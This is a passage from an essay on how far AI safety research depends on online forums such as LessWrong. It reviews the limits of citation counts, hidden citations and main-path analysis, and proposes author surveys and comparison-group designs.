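The neuroscience commenter from the 2023 exchange denied being cut off from academia. They wrote posts for neuroscientists, sent them drafts and emailed them questions about their papers. The commenter believed this had made their ideas known to far more neuroscientists than spending the same time on journal articles would have. Some authors had said the commenter might be the first person outside the project, apart from the referees, to read their paper closely. The commenter also compared alignment to climate modelling, where specialists mostly talk to one another in their own jargon and nobody regards this as a failure. The advocate of journal papers replied that the commenter was unusually active, and that most people on the forums would do better if they engaged with outsiders as much.

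Opinion inside the field is also less uniform than the word "monoculture" suggests. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts about how human-level AI might arrive and what could go wrong. Many gave the traditional answer, that misaligned systems might take over, but McLean found more opposition to such standard views than expected. Still, all 17 were at least somewhat persuaded that AI threatens humanity's existence, and McLean presents the results as a personal reading of loosely structured interviews. The disagreements show that these experts don't simply repeat a shared doctrine, though they could still have got their questions from the same few writers.

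A narrower charge of insularity would be easier to test. Transformer quotes a team of researchers who warned that a small, overlapping set of authors writes most of the papers claiming to find scheming in AI systems, and that these authors belong to a close-knit community that expects very powerful AI soon. Researchers could check the first claim against author lists and the second by interviewing the authors.

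### The authors nobody has asked

These accounts come mainly from people inside the safety community, its critics, and academics interested enough to join the discussion. Ordinary conference authors are missing. Most of the 2026 safety papers in the July census had no detected link to a safety organisation or funder, and nobody appears to have surveyed their authors on whether they read LessWrong.

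Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh have called for a detailed content analysis of the forums, which would show what ideas appeared there and when. Interviews could help show who used them. An analyst could pick 200 of the 2026 safety papers at random and ask one author of each where the research question came from, what they had read before starting, and whether they had left out a source. If all 200 replied, the estimated share who had read a relevant forum post would be accurate to within about seven percentage points. Authors may forget where they first came across an idea, so the interviewer should also ask for old notes, drafts and emails.

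## What citation measures can reveal about intellectual dependence

Researchers who work from reference lists have to infer where an author got an idea, whereas an interviewer can ask. Two people can draw very different conclusions from the same list.

### Four claims behind a citation count

If a conference paper on deceptive AI systems cites a LessWrong post, a reader might take the citation as evidence for any of four claims.

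| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the citation contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The authors knew the post | Reading notes, a comment they left under it, or their own word | Fairly good evidence |
| They used it | A definition, method or problem in the paper that matches the post in detail | Some evidence, depending on what the citing sentence says |
| They would have done otherwise without it | Their plans before they read it, and the other sources they could have used | Very little |
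| The post came first | Dated versions of the post and of the research | Some evidence, since the post existed when they finished the reference list |

Only the third claim is about dependence, and it doesn't follow from the other three. Researchers may have read an older post and adopted its definition when a textbook on their desk contained an equivalent one. In that case, they knew the post and used it, and the post came first, but their paper would have been much the same without it.

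Dependence doesn't require the first claim either. In the earlier invented example, Farah could depend on a forum post that she knew only through the preprint.

Researchers may cite a source they don't know well. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (Bornmann and Leibel, 2025) discusses authors who copy references from another paper's list or cite a text after a hasty look. In most of the studies it reviews, between 10% and 20% of citations contain an error, such as citing a source that doesn't support the statement.

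Priority is easier to establish than dependence, but it requires comparing the forum post's date with the date the research began. Authors can add a reference while revising a finished paper, perhaps because a reviewer suggested it, so a cited post may have appeared before the paper was published but after they had the main idea.

### Citation as debt and as persuasion

How much a missing citation means depends on why researchers cite. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), the sociologist Robert Merton described citation as the repayment of a debt. Scientists give their results away by publishing them, and others who use the work give them recognition in return. Each reference gives the cited scientist a "pellet of peer recognition" and shows readers where to check a claim. On this view, using a source without acknowledging it is a form of theft.

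If everyone followed Merton's norm, a paper that cited no forum posts would not have drawn directly on the forums. Merton knew that authors sometimes break the norm, but he thought the social penalties for breaking it showed how seriously scientists took it.

Another sociologist, Nigel Gilbert, argued in 1977 that authors cite to persuade. They choose work their readers already respect, because it makes their own claims look sound and important. An author who took a research problem from a LessWrong post might then cite a famous conference paper on a related subject, which reviewers would find more convincing. Someone writing for alignment researchers could have the opposite incentive and cite a popular post mainly to show familiarity with the community.

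Both views can be right about different references in the same paper, but they imply different things about a low rate of citations to the forums. On Merton's view, a low rate suggests that researchers made little direct use of forum posts, while on Gilbert's it may only show that the posts carry little authority with reviewers.

According to Bornmann and Leibel, people who use citation counts to judge influence assume that authors behave as Merton said they should. Bornmann and Leibel divide departures from this ideal into noise, which is unwanted variation between citation decisions, and bias, which is a systematic tendency to cite some works too much or too little. They illustrate this with an invented example in which ten papers could each cite any of five works. One work receives exactly the four citations it deserves, even though four of the ten decisions about it are wrong, because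 two papers cite it without having used it and two others use it without citing it.

Errors in citation counts can cancel out over a large sample if they go in both directions. A shared reluctance to cite web forums would consistently lower the count, and collecting ten times as many papers would make the estimate more precise without correcting that bias.

### How often a cited work matters

*What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (Tahamtan and Bornmann, 2019) reviewed 41 studies of citing behaviour from 2006 to 2018. In three studies that separated influential from incidental citations, fewer than about 15% were influential. One labelled 69 of 465 pairs of citing and cited papers as important citations. Another classed 10.3% of 3,143 references in 100 papers as influential. The third has the same totals as the first and seems to have reused its pairs, so it adds little independent support.

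These papers came from computational linguistics, which is closely related to machine learning, so the figures are more relevant here than results from medicine would be. The definition of importance is less suitable. In the study with 465 pairs, a citation was important if the citing paper used or extended the cited work, and incidental if it appeared in the related-work section or served as a comparison. A forum post that persuaded someone to study deception might well be cited only in the related-work section, and the citation would then count as incidental.

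Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022), in *How status of research papers affects the way they are read and cited*, avoided this difficulty by emailing corresponding authors on papers from 2015 and asking how much particular references had influenced the research choices in those papers. The 9,380 people who completed the survey provided data on 17,154 references in 15 fields.

Respondents rated influence on a five-point scale. A "minor" influence might have added a sentence to the discussion, a "major" one affected a core part of the paper such as the choice of method, and a "very major" one motivated the whole project. After excluding self-citations, Teplitskiy and colleagues found that 53.6% of references had at most a minor influence and only 17.6% had a major or very major one.

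If 100 safety papers each cited one forum post, and these citations were typical of the references in the survey, a post would have had a major influence on about 18 of the papers. The true number could easily be higher or lower, because the survey did not cover computer science and forum posts are unusual things to cite. An author who cites a post despite its low standing may have a particularly good reason.

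The survey also found that references to highly cited papers were more likely to have had a major influence on the researchers citing them. The estimated chance was 6.2% for a paper with a single citation and 20.6% for one with 10,000. This is some evidence against the idea that researchers cite famous work mostly for show, although about four out of five citations to even the most famous papers did not reflect a major influence.

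In an earlier review, *What do citation counts measure?*, Bornmann and Daniel (2008) warned that studies of citing behaviour vary widely in design and are hard to replicate. They nevertheless accepted evidence that people's motives for citing are not so random that citations are useless as a measure of impact. That seems a fair reading of the newer results too. A work with hundreds of citations has very probably influenced somebody, but we can infer little about a particular paper from a single citation.

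All these studies start from the references that authors included, whereas the biologists Michael and Barbara MacRoberts looked for influences left uncited. In 1986 they read 15 papers on the history of genetics and estimated that at least 719 references would have been needed to cover the influences they could recognise. The papers contained 216, or 30%. In *Problems of citation analysis* (MacRoberts and MacRoberts, 2010), they examined articles on biogeography, the study of where species live, and again found that most of the influence went uncited.

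Authors in biogeography cited certain types of influential article and left out other types that they used extensively. If machine learning researchers have a similar custom of not citing web posts, a low forum citation rate could reflect that custom more than how much they use the forums. However, the MacRobertses judged for themselves what had influenced each text, and its authors might have disagreed.

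### Ideas that become too familiar to cite

Success can also reduce an idea's citations. Once the idea becomes part of a field's standard knowledge, people use it without naming its source, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". Few physicists who write about general relativity cite Einstein's 1915 paper, for example. Merton didn't think most such omissions breached the norm, because knowledgeable colleagues still recognise the source.

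Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, measured the effect in the full texts of arXiv papers. Their method had four steps:

1. They collected the passages around citations and recorded which phrases appeared with which cited papers.
2. A statistical model grouped the phrases and cited papers into topics.
3. They called a phrase a catchphrase if at least 95% of its uses belonged to one topic. A paper was foundational if it accounted for more than 5% of the phrase–paper pairs in a topic.
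4. They counted a hidden citation whenever a paper used a topic's catchphrase without citing any of its foundational papers.

"Quantum discord" belonged to a single topic in 1,916 of 1,919 cases, so a paper that used the phrase without citing a foundational paper on it had a hidden citation. Across 343 physics topics, foundational papers received on average 0.98 hidden citations for every ordinary citation. Meng and colleagues consider the figures for individual papers provisional because their model works with topics. They found similar patterns in computer science, including deep reinforcement learning.

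The more often papers mentioned a topic, the less likely they were to cite its source. The chance of a citation also fell with age, by roughly 20% over 20 years.

The gap can be much wider for shared resources. *Quantifying the Impact of Biobanks and Cohort Studies* (2024) searched titles, abstracts and acknowledgements for the names of biobanks, which store biological samples and health data for research. On average, a biobank's reach was about 13 times its citation count. A similar search could look for "LessWrong" and "Alignment Forum" outside the reference lists of conference papers, for instance where authors thank commenters.

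Works that become too familiar to cite have usually attracted many citations first. The foundational physics papers had 434 ordinary citations on average, compared with 1.4 for all physics papers in the corpus. Obliteration is therefore an unlikely explanation for a forum post's lack of citations if hardly any conference paper has ever cited it.

Meng and colleagues' method would also struggle to find a forum post whose idea researchers now use without citing it. The method identifies foundational works by how often papers cite them, and its records come from arXiv and an academic database. If a term began in a post and spread through a preprint, the method would probably identify the preprint as the source.

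### When a count is too low, too high or silent

Even a well-known post can lose citations to an intermediate work that people cite instead. When physics papers didn't cite the foundational work, they often cited a review or book in its place. Meng and colleagues traced these substitutes for four topics and found that in three, about 60% of hidden citations came from papers that cited another arXiv paper which cited the foundational work. Over the years, papers became less likely to cite the original directly but more likely to cite it either directly or through one intermediate paper.

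Forum ideas could spread in the same way through preprints and textbooks. A student who learns about reward hacking from a textbook will probably cite the textbook, or nothing. An analyst can trace the idea back to a forum post only if the textbook cites that post, and a conversation leaves no citation to trace. Some alignment researchers say that conversation is their main source of insights, so any citation measure may miss a good deal of influence.

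Passing mentions make citation counts overstate how much research depends on the forums. An introduction may cite a forum post alongside five papers to show that people worry about deceptive AI systems. The research would be the same without the post, but the paper would still count as citing the forum.

Citations that express disagreement are harder to judge. A count overstates acceptance of the forum's ideas if it includes papers that reject them. Yet a paper written to refute a post may depend on it completely, whereas research that cites a post only in a brief "but see" would hardly have changed without it. An analyst therefore has to decide whether to measure agreement with the forums or dependence on them.

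Negative citations may be rare, though the estimates in Tahamtan and Bornmann's review differ greatly. In one study of 25,617 citations in the humanities and social sciences, 2.83% were negative. A study of engineering papers classed 30% of citations as criticism, but it identified them by searching for words such as "however" and "but", and only 60% of them were classed correctly.

Citation counts can't show whether two groups reached the same idea separately. Suppose a forum author and a robotics team both worry that a machine might resist being switched off, and neither has read the other. Even if the forum author published first, the robotics paper doesn't depend on the post. If a reviewer later points out the post and the team adds a reference, the count rises by one even though the team developed the idea without it.

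The count also does not show when both groups draw on a common source, for example Bostrom's *Superintelligence* or Norbert Wiener's warning from 1960. Bibliographic coupling will link two texts that cite the same source, but if its argument reached both groups through talks and newspaper articles, the reference lists may not show it.

### One post, one preprint and forty papers

Two reasonable ways of counting citations can give very different results. In a hypothetical case, a researcher publishes a post on LessWrong that defines a new kind of deceptive behaviour, then turns it into a preprint. Forty conference papers cite the preprint, and two of them also cite the post. The count is two if it includes only direct citations to the forum, and forty if it also includes citations to preprints that began as forum posts.

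- share of papers citing the post directly = 2 / 40 = 5%
- share of papers reaching the post through the preprint = 40 / 40 = 100%

The traced share is 100% because the case includes only papers that cite the preprint. If the analyst had started with 500 conference papers on deceptive systems, including these 40, the direct share would be 0.4% and the traced share 8%.

A better choice of papers would still leave open what each one took from the preprint. Suppose that somebody could find out, with these results:

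| What the paper took from the preprint | Papers |
|---|---|
| A passing mention in the introduction | 24 |
| A dataset that the researcher created for the preprint | 9 |
| The definition from the post, though an equally good one was available elsewhere | 3 |
| The definition from the post, with no substitute available | 4 |

Nine papers depend on the preprint but not on the post, because the post had no dataset. Seven use the post's definition, and four of these would have differed in substance without it. So 4 of the 40 papers, or 10%, depend on the post. Two papers, or 5%, cite the post directly, but both could be among the 24 with a passing mention, in which case neither depends on it.

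The 10% is a share of papers, so it doesn't measure how much each one depends on the post. One team may have built every experiment around the definition, while another may have used it for a single test.

People who argue about "the influence of LessWrong" may mean either the ideas posted there or the effect of the forum itself, and citations cannot separate the two. If the researcher would have written the same preprint without posting anything, the four papers depend on the researcher's idea, and LessWrong was merely where it first appeared. If readers' comments corrected a serious flaw in the definition, the papers also depend on the forum discussion.

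### Designs that would test dependence

The easiest improvement would be to read the sentences in which papers cite a post. This would provide evidence of use by separating passing mentions from cases where the authors adopt a definition or continue an experiment. Researchers have tried to automate the task. Tahamtan and Bornmann report that a pioneering 2006 scheme identified a citation's function correctly at least 75% of the time. A later classifier was correct for 65% of the citations it marked as important. One of the most useful clues was the number of times a paper mentions the cited work.

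Those programs are older than today's language models, which may well do better. Forum citations are also probably few enough for people to read them all. The more serious weakness is that the wording around a citation doesn't always reveal the cited work's influence. Teplitskiy and colleagues point out that outside readers who see no sign of engagement tend to assume there was none, which exaggerates the share of empty citations. The method also misses sentences that use a post without citing it.

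Main path analysis would help trace ideas that pass through intermediate documents. The analyst draws an arrow from each cited document to every document that cites it, lists all the chains from the oldest documents to the newest, and counts how many chains include each arrow. The main path follows the arrows that appear in the most chains.

In the invented case, if the preprint cites the post, the arrow from the post to the preprint carries 40 chains. Every other arrow carries one, including the two that go straight from the post to a conference paper. The analysis would therefore identify the preprint as the main channel, which a direct count would miss. But if the researcher didn't cite the post, that arrow would be absent and the main path would begin with the preprint. An analyst would have to add the missing link by matching authors and titles, and the data would have to include forum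 posts.

Another weak point is that a busy arrow may consist of empty citations. Suppose that each citation in a chain has the 17.6% chance of reflecting major influence that Teplitskiy and colleagues found, and that the chances are independent. Then:

- two citations in a row = 0.176² ≈ 3.1%
- three citations in a row = 0.176³ ≈ 0.5%

Some links are much stronger than average, such as the one between a post and a preprint by the same author. But a long chain of ordinary citations is poor evidence that the last paper was influenced by the first document.

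Dating a term's first appearance could show whether the forums or the conferences used it first. This works best for distinctive terms. Meng and colleagues measured how narrowly a phrase points to particular papers, with lower scores meaning a narrower target. "Quantum discord" scored 4.07 and "quantum mechanics" 6.73. By the same logic, "corrigibility" should be a better term to trace than "robustness", which engineers used long before anyone wrote about AI alignment online.

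However, an idea can be older than the term for it. For 78.8% of the 880 foundational papers that Meng and colleagues identified, the catchphrase appeared in neither the title nor the abstract, which suggests that other people usually named the idea later. A forum author may have given a catchy name to something that academics already studied, or an academic may have renamed a forum idea. The method establishes only who came first, and even that requires archived copies, since authors can add a new term to an old post.

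Researchers need a comparison group to learn what would have happened without the forums. They could list 50 safety topics that forum authors discussed in detail before any conference paper on them appeared, and match each with a machine learning topic of similar age, size and difficulty that the forums ignored. They could then count how many topics in each group reached conferences within three years. If 20 of the forum topics and 15 of the others did, the difference would be five topics, or ten percentage points. Attributing all 20 to the forums would overstate their influence, because some new topics reach conferences anyway.

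Finding good matches would be very difficult. Forum authors may pick topics that were about to become popular, and growth they only foresaw would then look like growth they caused. Safety topics have also had their own funders and training programmes, so even a large difference could be due mostly to the money. Such a study would give an average effect across topics and couldn't identify which papers depended on a post.

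Asking authors would provide the most direct evidence of whether they used a source and what they would have done without it. Teplitskiy and colleagues also asked respondents when they had first come across each reference, with answers ranging from before the project started to the review stage. That question would be especially useful for forum posts, because a post that authors found while drafting the manuscript can't have given them the research question, though it may have changed how they described it.

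Self-reports have limits. Only 15% of the people Teplitskiy and colleagues contacted finished the survey. To test whether respondents exaggerated the influence of prestigious work, the team showed a random group of them each reference's citation count. Seeing the counts made no measurable difference to the influence they reported. That is reassuring, but researchers may find it more awkward to admit a debt to LessWrong than to a little-known journal article.

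The survey would need one important change. Teplitskiy and colleagues asked only about works in the reference list, so the same questions would miss every uncited post. Researchers could instead show authors the titles and summaries of relevant posts, whether cited or not, and include a few invented ones to measure false recognition. Suppose 30% of authors say they had read a real post before starting their project, and 10% say the same of an invented one. If authors who hadn't read the real post also claim to know it 10% of the time, and everyone who had read it says so, then:

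true share = (30% − 10%) / (100% − 10%) ≈ 22%

That would be an estimate of how many authors knew the post. The researchers would still have to ask the 22% what they would have done without it.
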